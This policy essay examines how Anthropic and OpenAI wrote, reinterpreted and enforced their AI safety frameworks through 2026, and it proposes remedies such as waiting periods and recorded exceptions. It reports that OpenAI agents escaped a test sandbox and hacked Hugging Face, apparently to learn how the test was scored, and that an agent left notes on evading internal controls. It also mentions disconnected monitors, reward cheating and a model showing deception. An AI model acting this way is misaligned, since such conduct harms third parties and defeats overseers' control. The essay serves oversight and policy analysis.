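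Anthropic would probably have dropped the promise even if it had followed those rules perfectly. Running tests on time neither slows down competitors nor makes it easier to keep out a foreign government's hackers. As staying in the race became more valuable, Anthropic had more to lose by pausing.

Two other early rules might have made more difference. One was the promise to plan the company's finances for a pause, which would have made stopping less costly. By March 2025, that part of the policy covered procedures and exercises for a pause but no longer mentioned money. The policy had never required Anthropic to show outsiders that it could afford to stop.

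The other was a promise to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. Anthropic openly dropped this in March 2025, less than two months before it activated its ASL-3 protections, and it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards. If it had kept this promise, it would have had to write down what security against governments required, and it might have had to admit publicly that it could not provide that security. The promise to pause would probably have ended anyway, but it could have ended about nine months earlier, before more people relied on it.

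Nobody outside Anthropic could have forced it to keep the promise. The board had to consult the trustees but did not need their agreement, and SB 53 requires a company only to publish and justify a material change. Public embarrassment and internal resistance had some effect, since Karnofsky needed about a year to get the revision through. But to save the promise, they would have had to outweigh Anthropic's interest in keeping its place at the front of the industry. Williams and Freund had already thought the company unlikely to pause, and Karnofsky wrote that a long voluntary pause was never a core aim of such policies.

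Anthropic has since paused, though no promise required it to. In its July 2026 policy, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy does not cover. It temporarily halted some training around the start of September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. On November 30 its chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The release pause may yet meet those conditions, but an outsider reading the policy in February could not have counted on a pause.

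## What happened when AI safety rules first applied to real models?

Anthropic never had to pause under its old policy, but it did have to follow other parts of the policy at some expense. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before, without knowing whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. Over the next year and a half, Anthropic and OpenAI had several more chances to apply a safety rule before anything went wrong. They took some of these chances, but in other cases they acted only after their models had broken into somebody else's computers.

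### A precaution without proof

Anthropic had to use ASL-3 safeguards unless it could show that a model was safely below the threshold for weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why it could not show this for Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. On release day, Anthropic was still determining whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it had not.

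The ASL-3 standard covers misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, Anthropic built classifiers, separate language models that read prompts and answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. It trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations, and at first they covered only biological weapons. Someone trying to make such a weapon would need a long series of answers, so the classifiers do not have to block every harmful fact. Anthropic concentrated on "universal" jailbreaks, which reliably get past the safeguards on many different questions, and paid outsiders to find them. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption.

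Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of its model weights. Any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its network. Because the weights are very large files, this is meant to slow down copying enough for the company to notice a theft.

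Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related jobs, just within the 5 to 10 percent the standard had anticipated. The classifiers needed "moderate" extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that staff also had to build the classifiers into the company's products, deal with annoyed customers, decide on requests for exemptions and make sure that partners offering Claude on other platforms ran the classifiers too. He was still unsure whether the result had justified so much of the company's effort.

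Nobody outside Anthropic could have forced it to do this. The company had written the rule, decided that it applied and judged its own compliance. But publishing a report on the safeguards made them harder to loosen. Karnofsky recalls that when staff considered changing how the classifiers worked, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

Two studies from February 2026 help explain why Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of a high risk nine months later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in producing a virus, some with help from AI models and others with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters,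 more than doubled it, or had any effect in between. AI may have helped with growing cells, one of the easier steps. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at this step, compared with 63 percent of those without it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much clearer effect on computer-based tasks, where AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. These tasks don't require the manual skill that makes laboratory work difficult, so the two results don't contradict each other. Even with this result, Anthropic's rule would not have applied if it had required proof of danger.

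This is a good example of early enforcement, though Anthropic sacrificed little. If the risk was small, the company wasted some staff time and computing power and annoyed some biologists. It never had to choose between following the rule and releasing its best model.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, at which a model removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. But it couldn't rule this out, so it treated the model as High. Anthropic had taken a similar approach with Claude Opus 4.

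OpenAI added safeguards against misuse of the model, such as automatic monitoring and identity checks for some users. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

OpenAI's framework has a table that lists the risks at each level of danger beside the required safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use of the model inside OpenAI, and sets no other condition. The risk column describes two dangers. The first is that attackers could use the model to launch many more cyberattacks. The second is that the model might get around OpenAI's own controls, a risk that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

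OpenAI maintained that the phrase in the risk column also limits the safeguard. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant that the safeguards are necessary only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

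This reading has some logic, since misalignment safeguards address the second danger, which requires autonomy. Another part of the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. Taken literally, that would cover earlier models that OpenAI treated as High in biology, so OpenAI may well have assumed a condition of long-range autonomy there too without writing it down.

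But the critics' reading is more natural, because the safeguards column contains a plain requirement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 text, had also concluded that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards.

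Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which checks a model's actions only afterwards, would not be adequate for a report on misalignment safeguards. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

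OpenAI was therefore more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It applied the safeguards when it could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability, but relied on expert judgement and did not apply them when it could not measure autonomy well. Had it been equally cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose and revise its own safety plan, and only forbids violating the plan or lying about it. OpenAI could have revised the framework's wording before the release. Instead it reinterpreted the wording on release day, though it did so openly.

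California's attorney general could have settled the question. A spokesperson said the office was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan mentioned no finding by the state when she reported on the dispute again in July. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they too can wait until release day to explain what an unclear rule means.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

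In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, largely on their own. To measure that ability accurately, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers. It had put the agents in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test.

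In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had told them to attack, and there is little sign that they had any larger plan.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. KQED explains that this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. The threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The break-in physically hurt nobody and fell far short of that threshold, so OpenAI didn't have to report it and disclosed it voluntarily. Even if OpenAI had reported it to the state,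 the report might not have become public.

It was less clear whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, as SB 53 also requires. If a model reaches the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, which is above High, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models …* (Nolan, 2026) that the July models seemed to have reached this level.

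A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston acknowledged that the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough to meet the first criterion. The second looks closer to what happened, but OpenAI could still dispute whether the targets were defended well enough or the attack was new enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold, and said only that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

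OpenAI later rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and the UK AI Security Institute's own tests supported those ratings (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, December 2026). OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its framework allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI's own leadership decides whether it has done so.

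Johnston linked the July incident to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The July agents had reportedly operated for days, and he asked where the safeguards were now.

Enforcing the rule in February would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. The February dispute was about a different model and the safeguards for its ordinary use inside the company, whereas the July agents were taking part in a hacking test without their usual filters. By July, the models had both abilities, so they needed the safeguards under either reading of the rule. Enforcement in February might have made OpenAI build better monitoring sooner, but nobody has shown that such monitoring would have caught these agents. OpenAI's narrow reading probably did more harm by making the safeguards depend on an ability that the company could not measure well. OpenAI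 might therefore not know that the safeguards were required until its agents had demonstrated that ability.

### Lawyers and regulators respond

On August 3, the attorneys general of fifteen states, not including California, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop running advanced hacking tests until it could show that it could control them. They also suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The letter alone could not force OpenAI to stop the tests, but a company that destroys records after such a warning risks penalties if the case goes to court.

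The attorneys general also cited press reports of earlier warning signs. An agent had apparently left notes on how other agents could escape OpenAI's internal controls, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, mostly from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026).

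These warnings resemble the O-ring damage at NASA, but NASA's engineers knew about that damage and accepted it. The attorneys general instead cite reports that OpenAI's staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from their tests. A company that never notices a warning hasn't come to accept it as normal, but failing to notice it is about as worrying.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The central allegation is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). This claim of carelessness doesn't depend on whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident. The earlier misbehaviour could matter a great deal, because a company that has already seen its agents get round their controls will find it harder to argue that a break-in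 was unforeseeable.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within the month, because both had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026), some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, which might leave the Commission without authority over such tests.

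If the Act does apply, the companies risk larger fines under it than under SB 53. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face case. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models this way if the legislature refused.

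The proposal would close a gap, because a law that applies mainly to released models misses the period when developers know least about a model. The gap was predictable, because California's legislators had defined a critical incident by the harm it caused. The law therefore did not require developers to report serious failures of control that did little damage, even though these are the low-stakes cases from which a regulator could learn the most.

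### Pauses and delays

Both companies also slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026, for different reasons.

| Period | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Riskier kinds of training on unreleased models, for several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its agents |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
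| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November to January | Anthropic | First stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | A new standard that it did not yet meet |

OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Both companies blamed this kind of training for part of their agents' behaviour, because a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold later that month, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the second pause and the changes the company made, such as cutting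 its most advanced training off from the live internet.

Anthropic first disclosed its summer pause on September 1. By then it had resumed most of the training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), though some of the riskiest kinds were still on hold pending review or better monitoring. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and they could not return to their old jobs until their teams met set security criteria. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) dates the start of these moves to April, before the July incidents.

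OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to applying a rule, because the company gave up a planned launch over a test result. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, adds that the model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within its permitted tasks. But OpenAI was then rewriting its safety rules because of the July break-in, so nobody can tell whether it would have withheld the same model in June.

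No incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, according to its chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had decided to require better security and alignment before it trained its next generation of models. It therefore postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

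### Are the delays big enough to matter?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, doubts that the delay will achieve much. Anthropic's researchers can keep working on better methods while pretraining is paused, so most of the company's progress continues. In his group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

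Amodei and Lifland may both be right about the six-week delay, because a delay can hurt a company in a close race without giving the rest of the world much more time. The delay's value as a signal depends on how much Anthropic itself sacrificed.

But outsiders can't easily measure that sacrifice either. One commenter on a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and now need its computers for the later stages of training them, in which case it would have given up little by pausing. Another commenter replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. Even if so, outsiders are relying on whistleblowers to check a claim that Anthropic could document itself. The announcement also came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when it had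 reason both to look responsible and not to fall behind.

Others objected to how the companies decided. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the summer pauses as a first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) called even the standard Anthropic holds up as an example to competitors "woefully inadequate". According to The Next Web, a Google DeepMind employee said that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI ever would.

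### Early enforcement or reaction to harm?

Few of these decisions were early enforcement in the full sense of applying an existing rule before the harm it is meant to prevent. The ASL-3 activation clearly was. California had an opportunity to enforce early with GPT-5.3-Codex, but it took no known action on that complaint and sued only after the break-in. The summer and September pauses were reactions to incidents. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra falls in between, because it came before the model's release but after OpenAI had recently learned from the failures of others.

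Anthropic's November delay was early, if Amodei's account is accurate, but the company was enforcing a standard it had raised itself rather than a rule outsiders already knew about. It found that it fell short of that standard and waited. It had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so it evidently could hold back without one. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that a company can take safety seriously without binding itself in advance. The delay also bears out Adler's complaint, because nobody outside could have predicted it, and Anthropic was free to choose a standard that would take six weeks to meet rather than two years.

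The summer's events may have had an influence even without a triggering incident, since a company that holds back before its next accident is still doing so after several others. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development. Nolan reports that the wave of incidents prompted the letter, which Amodei also signed. By late November, California had sued Anthropic's main competitor.

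Anthropic has adopted one new rule before its next model arrives. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. Lifland's group estimates that continuing to follow the rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, more than the six-week delay does. Lifland also sees value in practising the method while the waiting period is short. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, so they may be able to check whether it waits.

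## How can a rule be strict and still be corrected?

Anthropic could drop its 14-day wait as easily as it adopted it, perhaps when a competitor pulls ahead. If the wait were almost impossible to drop, Anthropic might have to keep it even after learning that it achieves nothing. Every safety rule has this problem to some degree, because making a rule harder to abandon also makes it harder to correct.

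A company can avoid part of the dilemma by separating the freedom to rewrite a rule from the freedom to ignore it. It can revise the rule often and still follow the current version until the new one takes effect.

### The case for provisional rules

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues for keeping safety rules provisional. Nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they study a narrow set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor's core. Drug regulators ask for trials that measure effects chosen in advance. AI developers in 2024 faced a much wider and vaguer set of dangers from models that did not exist yet, so they had no accidents to count. Karnofsky thought that mature risk management could take decades. He considered it unrealistic to delay AI development until then, as some people proposed, or to delay regulation, as others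 did.

Karnofsky wanted companies to develop safety rules the way they develop products, by releasing a rough version early and improving it. Companies had presented their first frameworks as provisional. Google DeepMind called its framework "exploratory", OpenAI marked its own "Beta", and Anthropic described its commitments as a "current best guess". Karnofsky asked critics to worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revised their frameworks, and whether they listed open questions and eventually resolved them. He disclosed that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

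The comparison with products is imperfect because users complain within hours about a bad app update, but usually nothing happens when a company weakens a safety rule. Nothing happened on most of NASA's flights with damaged O-rings, for example. Companies therefore learn quickly that a rule is annoying, but slowly, if ever, that it was protecting someone. A company that learns mainly from the quick feedback will tend to weaken its rules, even with good intentions. Counting revisions won't show this, because a revision that weakens a rule counts as much as one that improves it.

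Still, Karnofsky's argument requires only that companies can rewrite their rules quickly. It doesn't justify ignoring a rule that is in force or rewriting one quietly, so a company can accept the argument and enforce each rule strictly until it openly changes that rule.

### Rules a company can keep

The simplest approach is to promise less. Before adopting a rule, a company would check that it could comply today, or name the people and money that would let it comply in time. It would list more ambitious targets separately, as Anthropic does in its Roadmap. Everyone will notice a breach if a company has ten rules and always follows them, but if it has a hundred and some are impossible to follow, staff have to decide for themselves which ones to take seriously.

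However, the most important safeguards may be ones that nobody can provide yet. Anthropic could not honestly promise to keep out government hackers, so a framework limited to achievable rules would omit that protection. Companies can also exploit such a framework by promising only what they already do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* raised that suspicion about the first companies to sign in 2023. At least some rules should therefore require new work, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did.

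When a rule turns out to be bad, the company can still follow it this time, write down what was wrong with it, and change it for the next case. In 2024, Anthropic could have run its evaluations by the deadline, repeated them three days later with better methods, and then revised the schedule. If a company amends each bad rule quickly, it wastes effort on that rule only once.

Complying with a rule once to show that it is unreasonable works only if doing so is affordable and safe. No company will stop development for years to show that a rule was unreasonable, and none should publish test results that would help an attacker just because its policy requires it. A company can also comply in name only, for example by publishing an almost empty report on release day.

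### Slowing down the weakenings

A waiting period makes it harder for a company to change a rule just when the rule becomes inconvenient. A company that wants to weaken a rule announces the change but keeps following the old text for a fixed time, say 60 days. Changes that strengthen a rule take effect immediately. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay for economic rules. That is far too long for AI, but 60 days is only a guess at a better number.

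Even a 60-day wait before rule changes took effect would have mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before first applying it. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, delay Claude Opus 4, or openly grant itself an exception. In February 2026, a wait would have burdened the company little, because no pause was due, and it would have given people who had relied on the promise to pause two months' notice.

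A waiting period fits Karnofsky's argument less well than the other devices do, because it slows down revision. Applying it only to changes that weaken a commitment helps, but some changes strengthen one part and weaken another. Zhu counted such mixed changes as weakenings, and a company could do the same when applying a waiting period. A company could still evade the wait by announcing weakenings long before it needs them, or by abolishing the waiting period first. The wait should therefore also apply to any change that shortens or abolishes it.

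### Listing what changed

Outsiders can use a waiting period only if they can find the changes that weaken a commitment. Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty", under which a developer would have to list every material change to a commitment, say whether each one strengthens or weakens it, and let readers check the list against the text. Microsoft, which wrote that it was "adjusting" its schedule for discussing improvements, would have had to say that the interval had grown and that this weakened the commitment.

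California and the EU already require companies to explain their revisions. The EU's rules are in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | What the company provides | Does it identify each material change? | Does it state the direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The new text and a justification, published within 30 days | Not required | Not required |
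| EU Code of Practice | The new text and a changelog saying how and why it changed, sent to the EU's AI Office within five business days | Not required | Not required |
| Marked-up copy | Every edit to the text | Yes, but mixed with trivial edits | No |
| Enumeration duty | A list of material changes | Yes | Yes |

A company can satisfy either set of legal requirements with a general description that leaves readers to find the individual changes. SB 53, for example, requires a company to say why it changed its framework, but the company can do that without saying exactly what it changed. Companies' accounts of their changes did not become more complete after SB 53 took effect. On the strict count, companies failed to identify 60 percent of material changes in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67 percent in the five after, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

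Zhu also checked how much a marked-up copy adds, using Anthropic's small revision of its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1. The revision weakened four commitments and added one. The marked-up copy showed all five changes, while the changelog and version history left two of them unidentified. But Anthropic published nothing that gave the direction of those two, and six of the fifteen edits in the copy were purely editorial. Zhu says a marked-up copy would satisfy the duty automatically. That seems too generous, because readers would still have to work out each change's direction. Companies should publish both the copy and the list, because the copy makes it hard to leave a change out of the list and the list saves readers from searching through trivial edits.

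Companies could game the list by calling a weakening a clarification, or by deciding that a change is not "material", which SB 53 does not define. But outsiders can catch this if they have both texts. The Midas Project already logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and the EU's AI Office receives enough information to repeat Zhu's count for every company that has signed the code. Karnofsky's test also requires something like this list, because critics can't tell just by counting versions whether a company is resolving its open questions.

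### Exceptions that leave a record

When a problem can't wait for a revision, a company can grant a written exception that lists the rule, the reason, the person who approved it and the date it ends. The company publishes the exception, and the rule applies again automatically on the end date. Anthropic already uses automatic expiry when it approves employees' access to model weights. An end date means that people who want more time have to ask for it, so nobody has to take the unpopular step of ending the exception.

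Writing the exception takes some staff time, and publishing it may embarrass the company. If the exception concerns security, the company may have to withhold details that would help an attacker. The easiest way to abuse the system is to renew an exception indefinitely. For example, NASA followed its own procedure when it waived its launch constraint for six flights in a row.

A running count of exceptions would expose this, as long as the company also records how often the rule applied. Six exceptions in sixty releases may be harmless, but six in six mean that the rule is wrong or the company is ignoring it. The company could decide in advance that a second exception in a row needs approval from someone outside the project, and that after a third the company must either follow the rule or propose a revision to it.

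Honest companies record more exceptions, just as nurses on well-led teams reported more errors, so a low count of exceptions doesn't prove that a company is careful. A company can also keep its count at zero by deciding that its rules don't apply. It should log those decisions too, including any claim that a new model is "experimental" or "not a frontier model". These may be the most useful entries, because reinterpreting a rule can otherwise leave no record.

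The person who approves an exception should not be responsible for releasing the product on time. At NASA, Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters and also waived the constraint on them. OpenAI may have had similar pressure. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that executives there pushed for faster model testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. According to the report, the company also ignored staff concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in.

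An independent approver will usually know less about the product, though, and may miss the danger, as Michael Weeks did when he signed NASA's 1983 waiver. Independence is also limited inside an AI company, because an approver who owns shares gains from a successful launch. Product teams can make refusal harder by asking for a waiver the day before release, so the company should set an earlier deadline for requests.

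### Practising a halt

A company that refuses an exception to a safety rule must also be able to stop the release. It can practise by ordering a halt to the release of a harmless model, at a time the model's team did not pick. It can then record how long the halt took, who tried to override it, and which customers or partners nobody had warned. Anthropic's March 2025 policy already mentioned exercises for a pause.

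Karnofsky's argument strongly supports rehearsals, because a company can otherwise learn very little about a rule that has never applied. A rehearsal takes staff time and may delay a product. A company can game it by choosing a quiet week and a product nobody is waiting for, which tests its procedures but not its willingness to lose money. Halting a minor but profitable release for several days would be a better test. Even then, everyone knows the rehearsal will end soon, which makes it easier to accept than a real halt.

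### A late report, handled two ways

Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the recorded exception would work. This example assumes that, as Google's spokesperson said, the company had tested the model before release and only had to finish the documents.

Google set no public deadline for the report and called the release experimental. Whatever happened inside the company, from outside this looks like informal tolerance, and nobody had to ask whether the rule itself was reasonable. Another product team could conclude that reports can be late, without learning how late, and that calling a release "experimental" may be enough of an excuse.

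Now suppose that the product team sees two weeks before launch that the report will be late, and asks for an exception. The approver reads the raw test results first, because the exception covers only the writing. On release day, the company publishes this entry, which is invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Publish a safety report on release day |
| Exception | This model may launch before its full report is ready |
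| Reason | The tests are complete, but the report is not |
| Published today instead | A two-page summary of the results |
| Approved by | A named safety official outside the product team |
| Ends | Seven days after release |
| If the report is still missing | No new users until the company publishes it, unless the board approves another week |
| Record | First exception in six releases |

On the seventh day, anyone can check whether the company kept its word. If the report is missing, the company has to stop accepting new users or ask its board for another week. Both steps are mild enough for a late document, which fits the evidence for starting with small sanctions, but the company can't miss the deadline and do nothing.

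The record can also show that the rule needs correcting. Suppose the company has granted three exceptions in eight releases, each because a full report takes months to write. It could change the rule to require a short card on release day and the full report within 90 days. It would list the change as a weakening and follow the old rule until the waiting period ends.

However, a company official cannot grant exceptions to a law. The two-page summary might satisfy SB 53's release-day rule, but if it didn't, the company would be breaking the law even if it had followed its own procedure.

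### Checks from outside

A company could fill in such a record dishonestly, or leave out the exceptions that matter. In a third-party compliance review, outsiders check whether the company followed its own rules, for instance by comparing the record with internal messages and release dates. This is narrower than judging whether a model is dangerous and requires less technical skill. But the company has to show the reviewer confidential files and usually pays for the review, so it may prefer a lenient reviewer or limit what the reviewer can see.

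Frequent revisions can also mislead a careful reviewer. Zhu points out that auditors who work only from the current text accept every unannounced change as the new baseline. Auditors should check each decision against the version in force when it was made, and list what the company has changed since the last review.

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to hire outside auditors. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The two-page text calls for four layers of protection at each company: controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors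 who make sure the company fixes any problems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
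| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The wording is weakest for the boards. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies also have to hire their auditors a month before their internal minimum standards are due, so a company could choose its auditor first and then write undemanding standards for the auditor to check.

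Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", and the text allows that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. For now, a company that misses a deadline breaks its promise but does not break the law. The EU's AI Act is law, but signing the Code of Practice is voluntary.

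Under SB 53, California could sue a large developer that wrote a waiting period, a public record of exceptions or an annual outside review into its framework and then ignored it. The statute resembles one of the options Karnofsky suggested to regulators, which was to require companies to publish safety practices with certain general features but let them decide the details. The risk of a lawsuit also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep such provisions out of the framework.

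The accord's first deadline is a low-stakes case. If a company hires its auditor in mid-January instead of by December 31, the delay probably won't make anyone less safe. The White House could still ask the company to publish the reason for the delay and a new date.
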